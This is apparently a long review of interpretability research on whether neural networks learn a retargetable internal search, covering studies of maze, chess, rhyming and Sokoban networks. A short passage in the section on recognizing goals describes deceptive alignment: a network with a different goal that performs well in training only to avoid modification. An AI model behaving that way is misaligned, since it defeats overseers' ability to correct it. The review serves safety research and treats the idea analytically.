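An efficient search also needs heuristics, rules of thumb about which options to try first. A general search can be compact only if it doesn't need separate heuristics for each goal. Wentworth argues that heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. On a road map, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to almost any destination. One general way to produce heuristics is to ignore some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem, and use its solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance. Thane Ruthenis adds, in a comment that Wentworth accepted, that the world also creates direct pressure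 toward generality, because agents often face situations for which they can't have memorized a response.

*Searching for Search* (2022), a post from the AI company Conjecture, gives a different reason. If a process depends on many other parts of a network, changing almost any weight might break it. A module can change internally without affecting the rest as long as its inputs and outputs keep the same format, so modules might be easier to improve through training. This pressure toward modules is probably weak, though, because the same reasoning should apply to every function, and the ordinary networks in earlier sections were often only slightly easier to divide than their shuffled copies.

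The compactness argument is a reason to expect neither duplicates nor a merged goal, but it doesn't rule out leaks, and compactness may even make them more likely. The office robot needs to know how the rooms connect to plan a trip, and it may need the same knowledge to give a visitor directions. The most compact network would store that knowledge once and let both functions use it, so the search would have no narrow boundary. Compactness therefore gives more reason to hope that a search can be exposed than that it can be confined.

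### Reasons to doubt it

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubts that the systems people care about will run a retargetable search. In the discussion of Wentworth's proposal, he argues that a model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might pick the best of ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work would have gone into deciding which plans to propose. Giving the evaluator a new goal would not help much if the generator still proposed only plans suited to the old one. The office robot's generator, for example, might propose five routes to the kitchen and none to the mailroom.

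Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be thinking of search as guesswork, whereas good search algorithms use heuristics that work for many goals. Shah then described two designs that Wentworth might have in mind. In one, the whole network is a search for a single fixed objective, so training would favor shortcuts that work only for that objective. In the other, the network uses search as a subroutine to solve many different problems. Another part of the network would then have to choose those problems, and aligning that part would be most of the work of alignment.

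Wentworth chose the subroutine, but added that much of the choosing happens inside the search, when it breaks a problem into smaller ones. Researchers would replace only the goal of the outermost search and let it set its own subgoals. Shah found this design plausible and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail, but he still expected real systems to be tuned to their training tasks and to search very little. They also disagreed about the human brain. Wentworth thinks it must contain a retargetable search, since people manage to do almost any job they are given, though he concedes that they mostly act from habit.

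Another commenter objects that the best algorithms for a fixed amount of computing are usually specialized. The chess program Stockfish combines a search, which could pursue other goals, with heuristics that only help it win. Given a different goal, such as one about the number of pawns, it would lose the benefit of those heuristics and of its tables of solved endgames. Finding replacements might take a new learning process. Wentworth's side replies that very specialized systems are not the most dangerous, and that a retargeted system could be less efficient and still good enough, unless it had to compete with systems that nobody had retargeted. Retargeting may still be possible, but the objection suggests that it would make a system less capable, which developers under competitive pressure might not accept.

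The claim that training favors compact programs is also in dispute. Commenting on Wentworth's follow-up, Ivan Vendrov pointed out that training with the usual penalty on squared weights favors small weights, which is different from favoring short descriptions. He added that if trained networks really were compact programs, a model like GPT-3 should be compressible by a factor of 10 to 100, but in 2022 he put the practical limit at about two. Lucius Bushnaq, who later worked on parameter decomposition, replied, without giving a proof, that some of his mathematics hinted that the two kinds of simplicity are roughly equivalent. He also noted that a network's spare capacity need not consist of whole weights that can be deleted. Vendrov still rejected the compression argument, but he found Wentworth's points about general heuristics persuasive and became considerably more inclined to expect learned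 search.

Evolution, which produced people, is the usual example of a training process that produced a searcher, but it may be a poor guide to neural network training. Hubinger and colleagues note that evolution has to specify a brain through DNA, which forces it to compress, while ordinary training sets every weight directly. An unfinished essay, *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, also argues that deep learning lacks the properties that led natural selection to produce an inner optimizer.

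Duplicates are a particular risk in transformers. A transformer can't reuse weights within one pass for steps that depend on each other, so a search that evaluates plans in several stages would need a separate evaluator for each stage. *Searching for Search* concludes that this makes such a search much longer to describe and therefore less likely. If training did produce one, the copies would make it harder to confine. Some copies might also be unnecessary, since the small networks that learned addition twice had room to do so and no training pressure to share one copy.

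This objection has weakened since 2022 because many language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The same weights run again for every word, so a single evaluator could serve many steps of the search. (Hubinger and colleagues had already listed the ability to save and recall intermediate results among the conditions that favor mesa-optimizers.) But the text then carries results from one step to the next, so engineers who wanted to confine the search would have to control the text as well as the module.

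Training might not favor a cleanly divided network even if such a network could do the task equally well, as Filan and colleagues' dense networks with altered starting weights almost did. The reward depends on the robot reaching the kitchen, and a network with leaks between its parts can do that as well as one without.

### Recognizing the goal

A general search can take many goals as input, so finding one there doesn't establish the network's final goal. While the network plans the drive to Seattle, the input might contain an intermediate goal, such as reaching Sacramento. It might also contain someone else's goal. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network that has to predict people may learn to reason about how they pursue goals, then use the same machinery to pursue its own. A researcher who examined that machinery while it was predicting a person's trip to the mailroom could mistake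 that person's goal for the robot's.

Finding the intended objective inside a network can be misleading too. "Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes a network that has adopted its training objective from one that only represents it. The second kind might have a different goal and do well in training only to avoid modification, which the paper calls deceptive alignment. A probe could find the training objective in either network, so researchers need to know whether the evaluator uses that representation to score plans.

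Researchers also don't know what form a learned goal would take. In A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm, the goal is a location, while in the tree search that many game programs use, it is a function that scores positions. *Searching for Search* warns that a learned search may not contain recognizable plans either. Instead of searching through sequences of moves, a chess network might search through threats that every good plan has to deal with. A researcher who looked only for those sequences would conclude that the network doesn't search.

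Partly for such reasons, *Searching for Searching for Search* (Hudson, 2024) concludes that the undertaking has so many conceptual problems that it may not be worth pursuing. That seems too pessimistic for tasks in which the possible goals are known in advance. *Searching for Search* recommends studying networks trained on mazes or chess, where good performance seems to require looking ahead. In a maze, the goal is usually a place, so researchers can move it, look for activations that change with it, then alter those activations to see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

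## Goals and look-ahead located in maze, chess and language networks

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found activations that track a goal's position in a maze, then changed them to send the agent elsewhere. Other researchers have found activations that represent a chess network's future moves or the rhyme a language model is about to use. These results could mean that a network has a separate planning module, or only that it contains a signal people can read and edit.

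*Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of how language models complete rhyming couplets, defines two levels of evidence for planning. A place in the model's activations holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode the coming rhyme from it much better than from other places. It is a "causally active planning site" if replacing its activations with those from a run heading for a different rhyme redirects the model to that rhyme. Even a causally active site need not be a planning module, which would have to compute the plan, because the site may only hold a plan computed elsewhere in the network.

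### A goal in a maze

The maze network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At each step it receives a picture of the maze and either moves the agent one square or leaves it in place. Another team had trained it on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so training hardly distinguished between going to the cheese and going to the corner, just as red doors did not distinguish between the two agents in the previous section.

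Mini and colleagues then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. They analyzed 5,239 runs in which the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71 percent of them, and in many of the others it headed for the corner. A statistical model that used only three distances predicted the choice correctly 82 percent of the time. The agent was less likely to go for cheese that was far from the corner or far from the square where the paths divided. Straight-line distance to the cheese slightly improved the predictions even when the model included the number of steps. An efficient route planner would use only the number of steps, so the network may partly be responding to how close the cheese looks.

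About halfway through the network is a layer with 128 channels, each of which is a 16-by-16 map of the maze. The researchers looked at these maps and found 11 channels that were active at the position of the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's preferred action at the dividing square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The new cheese position sometimes lies in the same direction as the old one, so the 40 percent isn't a success rate.

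A broader test gave weaker support. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, replacing the selected channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26 percent when the cheese positions were random and by 0.88 percent when they matched. Much of the effect therefore came from something other than the cheese's position. However, replacing 11 random channels produced no such increase when the cheese moved, so the selected channels carry information about where it is.

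Mini and colleagues also edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation in one channel to a high value, out of 32,768 activations in the layer, often made the agent go to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure this control, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated

$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

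where $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent takes the correct step $a_i$ from square $s_i$, and *t* is the number of steps on the shortest path. The result is a kind of average probability per step. In 13-by-13 mazes, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

These figures make the control look more reliable than it is. If each step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-step path without deviating only about 1.3 percent of the time, though it could deviate and still reach the target. Control was weaker in larger mazes and for targets farther from the path to the top-right corner, but the edits made the agent more likely to reach the target at every distance. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

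In another experiment, they recorded how the layer's activations differed with and without the cheese, and subtracted this difference while the agent moved. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese and often acted as if it weren't there. Adding the difference, however, didn't make the agent more likely to go for it. A similar edit for the corner attracted the agent when added but didn't repel it when subtracted. If these edits controlled how strongly the network pursued each goal, we would expect them to work in both directions. The cheese edit seems to hide the cheese. It transferred to other mazes only when their cheese was within about two squares of the original position.

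Mini and colleagues therefore found a readable signal that partly controls behavior, not a separate module. Any network that goes to the cheese needs to know where the cheese is, whether it compares routes or simply follows a learned attraction. Editing that information changes where the network acts as if the cheese is, but leaves its goal the same, whereas retargeting a search would mean replacing the goal itself. The experiments didn't locate a process that finds routes, or the part of the network that decides between the cheese and the corner. They did show that the corner can still attract the agent after an edit to the cheese channels, and this kind of lingering influence would make a search hard to control.

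### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without that program. The network then chooses each move in a single pass and still plays far better than most amateurs. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the board's 64 squares as a language model treats a word. Training rewarded the network for matching the results of an external search, so learning some look-ahead of its own would have been useful.

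Strong players can judge many positions without looking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected positions where that would be difficult. They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move, and kept a puzzle only if Leela gave every correct move by the player a probability of at least 50 percent while a much smaller network gave none of them more than 10 percent. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent, remained. This is a sensible way to test whether Leela can look ahead, but it doesn't show how often Leela does so in ordinary games. The selection also favored sacrifices. The opponent's reply went to the same square as the player's first move in 83 percent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original ones. Results were generally weaker in the other 17 percent.

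In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues call these the first, second and third moves. If Leela looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though no piece moves there until the third move.

They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the winning move for reasons the smaller network mostly missed. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the winning move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding that square, the changed square and the first move's destination, the most influential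 square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, enough to lower 50 percent to 37 percent.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination, which the researchers describe as moving it "backward in time". The head has 4,096 attention entries, one for each ordered pair of squares. Zeroing only the entry for these two squares reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. But in puzzles whose first two moves had different destinations, zeroing the other entries reduced the log odds more. The head therefore seems to be one route for look-ahead that matters mainly in certain kinds of position.

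Other heads seem to help compute the third move's consequences. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In longer puzzles, they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from moving information out of the third move's destination square, except to the square the piece would move from. The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles.

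They also trained a probe to predict the third move's destination, $t_3$, from the first move's destination, $t_1$:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\text{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}Vh_{t_1}+c\big)$$

Here $h_y$ stands for the activations on square *y*, and *U*, *V* and *c* are learned parameters. The probe scores how well each square's activations match those on the first move's destination, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe was right 92 percent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 percent for a copy of Leela with random weights, so the information comes mainly from what Leela learned rather than from the probe. The 92 percent applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and in which the replies are largely forced.

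### Whether the look-ahead is a search

A network can look ahead without searching, because searching also requires comparing alternatives. Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle and say they didn't test whether Leela compares several.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves and found weak but detectable information about the seventh. It also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Patching the third move's destination in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This is good evidence that Leela represents both lines.

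This is weaker evidence that Leela compares the two lines. The probabilities of all the moves add up to one, so anything that makes one move less likely makes the others more likely. Leela could process each line separately, with the two affecting each other only in the final output. Cruz's analysis of the attention head fits this, since the head appeared to carry information within each line but not between them. If Leela scored both lines by a common criterion, such as the chance of winning, and then chose the better one, that would still be a simple search. But it might instead recognize two familiar patterns that each favor a different move. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

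The heads are partly general and partly specialized. The same head responded to similar patterns of destination squares whether they occurred early or late in a line, so Leela seems to reuse it for different future moves. But that head mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more when it didn't. A general search would be less likely to use different parts for different kinds of position.

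Even when the look-ahead works, it may not determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move Leela would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favored the winning move but the final output didn't. The look-ahead still appeared to work in these puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles that Leela solved, and the single attention entry mattered more than all the head's other entries combined in 61.6 percent of cases.

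Later layers usually replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a quieter one. In 63.4 percent of the puzzles, the winning move ranked first until the last dense part of the network. Sandmann and colleagues ran these positions through the search that supplies Leela's training targets, and it gave the winning move an average of 93.1 percent of the weight, so the training objective doesn't explain the switch to quieter moves.

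They suspected a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that Leela would give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 percent of the 8,648 puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift led Leela to solve 519 that it had missed before and miss 129 that it had solved. But Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift must have done more than unblock solutions that earlier layers had already found. Puzzles often reward bold moves, so making Leela bolder would help with many of them even if a preference for safety did not cause the original failures. The evidence that later layers override the look-ahead is strong, while the safety explanation is plausible but less certain.

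Like the office robot's habit, this is a leak, and it occurs in a network that people actually use to play chess.

Leela therefore provides a readable signal, good evidence that the signal affects the move, and one of the routes by which it does so, but not a separate look-ahead module. The third move's destination doesn't correspond to a fixed part of the network, because the square differs from puzzle to puzzle and the same weights process all 64 squares. The attention heads are parts of the network, but those that follow piece movements occur throughout its layers and probably have simpler uses too. None of the three studies isolated a group of heads that does little besides look-ahead, or found a goal that researchers could replace.

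### Rhymes chosen before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024, often chooses a rhyme before starting the line that will end with it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word, which is possible because language models write one word at a time.

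"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" replaces the dense parts of a language model with a transcoder that has 30 million features, then traces how those features influence one another on particular prompts. The replacement doesn't reproduce the model perfectly, so the paper tests its explanations by changing activations in the original. In one example, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it" and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

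Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that suppressing "rabbit" at this point made the model write a line ending in "habit". Adding "green" instead produced a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed both rhymes and added "green" at different positions in the text, but this changed the probability of the final word only at the line break.

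In the "green" result, nothing later in the line restored the rhyme, so the word represented at the line break must have had more influence than any check for rhyme at the end. But these experiments suppress a feature by forcing it to a negative multiple of its usual value, which is a stronger intervention than removing it. The result therefore shows that the feature can control the ending, but gives less information about how much the model normally depends on that feature.

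Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. The model may not plan in the other half, or the transcoder may lack features for the words it plans. Their tracing method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. So the study shows that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not that it usually does.

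Later studies looked for similar planning in other models. *What's the plan?* (2026) used simpler methods that work on many models, and found that steering the models' activations could change both the rhymes they wrote and their answers to questions. The circuits it describes broadly match those described for Haiku.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a more limited result for the Qwen-3 family. It distinguishes forward planning, in which a model represents a later word and then uses it, from backward planning, in which that word also shapes the words leading up to it. In models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, steering the rhyme features changed the rhyme, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers steered a model toward a new rhyme, kept the words it wrote, and let it finish the line without steering. The model returned to the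 original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time, so the earlier words had not strongly set up the new one. This figure is somewhat too high because the test included only examples in which the models had originally rhymed. Anthropic, by contrast, describes Haiku as writing the whole line to reach the planned word. Both results may be right, since the models and methods differ.

It is also unclear whether Haiku's planning is a search. "Rabbit" and "habit" look like two candidates, and comparing how well each could end the line would be a search. But the first line could also activate words that rhyme with "grab it" and relate to a carrot, and the model could then use the most active one without comparing them. Suppressing "rabbit" would produce "habit" in either case, so that result doesn't settle the question.

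In the terms of *Where's the Plan?*, the line break is a causally active planning site. But like the squares in Leela, it is a position in the input rather than a part of the network, so the finding is evidence of a readable signal that can control the output, not of a separate planning module. To test for a module, researchers could ablate the neurons that produce the planned rhyme and check whether the model also loses the ability to prepare answers to questions while its ordinary writing stays intact.

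## How a recurrent network plans in Sokoban

The maze, chess and language studies found signals that influence what a network does, but not the process that produces a plan. Researchers have learned much more about that process in a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They can read its plan from its activations, and they have traced many of the weights that build the plan and choose between alternatives.

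### The game and the network

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playable area.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network, a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They trained it by reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game's rules or a search procedure. In the version later researchers studied, an encoder processes a picture of the level, and then three recurrent layers run in sequence. The sequence runs three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a map of the level with one activation per square.

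The layers are a convolutional form of the LSTM. At each square, a layer calculates four gates, *i*, *j*, *f* and *o*, from the encoded picture, the output of the layer before it and its own previous output. It then updates a memory *c* and an output *h*:

$$c_{\text{new}}=f\odot c_{\text{old}}+i\odot j,\qquad h=o\odot\tanh(c_{\text{new}})$$

The symbol ⊙ means that the layer multiplies the values separately for each channel and square. The gate *f* controls how much of the old memory remains, *i* and *j* determine what the layer adds to it, and *o* scales the output.

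A DRC uses the same weights at every tick, and its activations carry over from one move to the next. It could therefore use one set of weights to extend a plan many times, unlike a transformer in a single pass.

After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99 percent of new levels from the easiest set. A large network without recurrence solved 96 percent, and three networks with structures designed for planning solved between 56 and 84 percent.

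### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues then tested whether the trained network could use more computing time. They made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same picture. With this extra time, the network solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A fully connected LSTM did not improve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC, with 1.29 million parameters, and found a similar effect. Six extra steps raised its success rate on medium levels from 76.6 to 81.3 percent. It newly solved 6.9 percent of all medium levels but failed another 2.2 percent that it had solved without the extra steps. When it ran without them on levels that it could solve only with them, it put the first box on a target about four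 steps too early, which suggests that it acted on an unfinished plan.

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these cycles begin in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps eliminated about 75 percent of these early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. The movement therefore seems to matter less than the extra time it gives the agent.

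### Reading the plan square by square

A network could benefit from extra time without planning, for instance by gradually improving its estimate of the next move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for a plan in the activations of another DRC. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible prediction for each.

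Each probe received only the 32 activations at one square in one layer, yet it did far better than probes that received the picture. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares hardly helped. The network therefore stores each part of its plan at the square where that part will happen.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. From tick to tick, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, a short route turned out to be blocked and a longer one replaced it. These observations come from selected examples, but a measurement over 1,000 levels also supports the idea that the plan develops over time, because the probes predicted the agent's later behavior better and better during 15 extra ticks.

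To test whether the plan affects behavior, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its direction for the first step to the activations at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of trials, depending on the layer edited. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56 to 81 percent of trials. Adding random directions of similar size succeeded in 28 to 34 percent of trials for the agent and 4 to 32 percent for boxes, so disruption alone explains only part of the effect.

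Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried a harder version of this test, editing the plan at ordinary moments in difficult levels. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90 percent of pushes 50 steps in advance. Editing a box's direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49 percent of cases. Because the network seldom followed edits that would have trapped a box, they also counted a case as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, which raised the figure to 82.5 percent.

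Edits to the agent's own route succeeded much less often, 7 percent of the time on average and 21 percent by the generous count. The agent's steps mostly follow from where it has to push the boxes, so changing only its route leaves the main plan intact. Even after a successful edit, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead once the researchers stopped intervening.

### Channels that store moves

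Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes weren't necessary, because individual channels already store the moves. They inspected all 96 channels in their DRC and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What the channels represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which the agent will push a box from a square |
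| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave a square |
| Combined paths | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entities | 8 | Mainly the targets, and sometimes the agent or boxes |
| Unlabeled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The 59 channels in the first three groups are called path channels. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box right from that square once a box is there. Some channels store moves up to about ten steps ahead, while long-term channels store later ones. Two boxes can therefore cross the same square in different directions, because the later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has finished the earlier one.

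This network's channels, which are part of its architecture, are also good units for describing its computation, which was often not true of neurons in other networks. The group's 2024 paper trained sparse autoencoders on the same kind of network, and the autoencoders' features for the next move scored an average of 5.9 percentage points lower than single channels. Channels probably work well because the gates act on each one separately, which fixes the axes, much as a ReLU does. The network's encoder consists of two linear layers, so its axes are not fixed in this way. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied its weights by those of the following layer to get the picture's direct effect on each channel.

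To test whether the path channels store the plan, they erased the previous values of selected channels and let the network recalculate them from the picture and the remaining channels. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3 percent. The plan is therefore mostly in the path channels, but the other channels also store something useful.

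Editing these channels directly also changed the network's next action more often than using probes did. By the generous count, direct edits changed it in 86.3 percent of cases for box channels and 53.2 percent for agent channels, compared with 82.5 and 20.7 percent for the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also relied on channels that were only correlated with the plan.

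### One plan from start to finish

The simplest illustration is a level in which a box (B) can reach its target (T) by two equally short routes:

```
B → → ↓
↓     ↓
↓     ↓
→ → → T
```

On the first tick, the encoder activates the "box down" and "box right" channels on a few squares around the box and around the target. It activates "down" on the squares above the target and "right" on the squares to its left, because a box moving down or right would reach the target from those squares.

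The network then extends these fragments with small grids of weights that Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels. If "right" is active at one square, a forward kernel also activates it at the next square to the right. A backward kernel activates it at the next square to the left, so a route can grow from the target toward the box. Other kernels make turns, for example by passing activation from "right" to "down". These turn kernels have smaller weights, so routes tend to continue straight until something blocks them.

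Each convolution extends a route by one square, but the network applies these kernels in several layers and on every tick. Targets, boxes and walls contribute negative values that stop the routes from extending too far. The kernels contain part of a model of the game, since they encode where a push would move a box and which moves are impossible.

Both routes soon reach the box, where "down" and "right" are now active on the same square. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another and reinforce themselves, so a small difference grows. Suppose that "down" starts at 0.55 and "right" at 0.45, and that each update adds half of a channel's own value and subtracts half of the other's. The values become 0.60 and 0.40, then 0.70 and 0.30, then 0.90 and 0.10, and one more update pushes "right" below zero. (The real network has more channels and its gates limit the values,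 but the principle is the same.)

In the level that Taufeeque and colleagues examined, "down" prevailed over "right" during the second step because it reinforces itself slightly more. The extension kernels then stabilized the rest of that route. When the researchers deleted the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes remained active, which is good evidence that these weights select one route.

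The agent must stand above the box to push it down, so another kernel copies the "down" plan into an agent channel, one square higher, and the agent channels compute a path to that square. Four channels pick out the move planned at the agent's current position. Four more channels spread this move across the whole map, and the final layers convert it into an action. After the move, the new image cancels the completed part of the plan.

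The same kernels allow the network to abandon a bad route. In a larger level, a route grew backward from the target, went past a useful turn and ran into a wall. The wall produced a negative value, which the kernels passed back along the route. This weakened the route enough for the turn to become active, and the new route connected with the route from the box. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

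They repeated this test at many similar moments in 512 levels. Changing the negative value prevented the neighboring part of the plan from fading in 85 percent of cases for long-term channels, but only 49 percent for short-term ones. Short-term channels also become negative when another direction wins, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily weaken the explanation.

### How much of the behavior this explains

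A good account of a mechanism should let researchers fix some of the network's failures. The DRC fails on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares because its activations fade as the route gets longer. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares without further training. Larger changes could make it get stuck on wrong routes. They also found path channels and extension kernels in four other DRCs they had trained from different starting weights, so the mechanism isn't unique to one network.

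The explanation is incomplete. Its clean kernels are averages over many individual kernels, most of which differ from the ideal pattern, often by a shift or an extra square or two. The researchers also tried to predict each channel's activations from the positions of objects and the agent's future moves. The predictions' average correlation with the real activations was 66 percent for box channels, 51 percent for agent channels and 48 percent for combined channels. The researchers consider these figures lower limits because a simple linear model can't capture routes that are still developing or that the network has rejected.

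The account explains how the network plans a route for one box better than how it coordinates several. The agent sometimes moves one box partway, works on another and then returns to the first, and the researchers don't know how it decides when to switch. In one level, it kept trying to put two boxes on the same target, removing each to make room for the other. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Researchers could measure how much remains unexplained by writing the proposed algorithm as a separate program and counting how often it chooses the same moves as the network.

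### Whether planning is a separate module

Little information needs to pass from the planning process to the agent's actions. Editing the four channels that hold the next move at the agent's position changed the action in 98.9 percent of cases, and editing the four that spread it across the map did so in 99.7 percent. Nothing downstream seems to override these channels regularly, whereas the later layers of the chess network Leela often override its look-ahead. The edits show that the channels can determine the action, but they don't rule out another route to it. Researchers could test for one by removing the information from all eight channels and checking whether the agent still makes sensible moves.

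There is no comparable boundary where information enters. The encoder sends the picture to all three layers on every tick, and each layer contains both path channels and other kinds of channels. The network keeps rebuilding the plan from the picture, so removing the plan once wouldn't confine the process for long.

A graph method that uses signed weights could also wrongly separate the "down" and "right" channels because they inhibit each other, even though that inhibition is part of a single choice in the planning process.

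Many path channels also do more than store moves. The researchers informally describe one combined channel as mainly marking the targets, and another as growing steadily more active on wall squares over time. The network also predicts its future reward, probably in part by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, it uses the plan both to choose moves and to predict reward.

It is harder to tell whether planning is separate from the network's other abilities, because the network was trained only to play Sokoban. Even recognizing a wall is useful mainly because it helps the agent plan. A test for double dissociation requires a second ability, which a DRC trained on both Sokoban and an unrelated task would have.

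### Whether the goal is separate

An extension kernel continues a route in the same way whether the route began at a box or at a target. The goal affects path-finding mainly through the weights that start routes at targets and stop them there. In principle, changing those weights could let the same kernels find routes to other places.

But the network has no single input where someone could replace "put the boxes on the targets" with another goal. The encoder feeds target information to every layer, and eight entity channels also carry information about targets or other objects. This is closer to a merged goal, in the terms used for the office robot. Moving a target in the network's activations might send a box elsewhere, as editing the cheese channels redirected the maze agent, but it would not change the rule that boxes belong on targets.

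Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to editing a goal in the 2024 paper. They trained a probe to identify the next target where the agent would place a box, then edited the activations so that the probe would indicate another target. This changed the agent's action as intended in only 4.6 percent of cases, or 13.2 percent by the generous count. Edits using a similar probe for the next box worked little better. The target probe wasn't very accurate, with a score of 54 out of 100, so the network might represent its next target in a way that the probe missed.

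They also looked for a value attached to each possible plan, which a search would need to compare plans. A probe given activations from the whole map predicted the network's estimate of future reward almost perfectly. However, it did nearly as well with only each channel's average activation, probably because these averages indicate how many squares the agent will visit. Probes for individual squares revealed no separate values for different plans. The researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best.

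The 2025 paper instead describes the network as a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function that differs from the training reward. It argues that the strength of a path channel's activation works somewhat like a value, because stronger routes suppress weaker ones and obstacles lower a route's strength.

Training penalized the agent for each step, so it should favor short routes. In one experiment, researchers planted two unfinished routes in the network's activations, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7. When both needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter. The network therefore seems to usually prefer short routes because they connect sooner, not because it represents their length.

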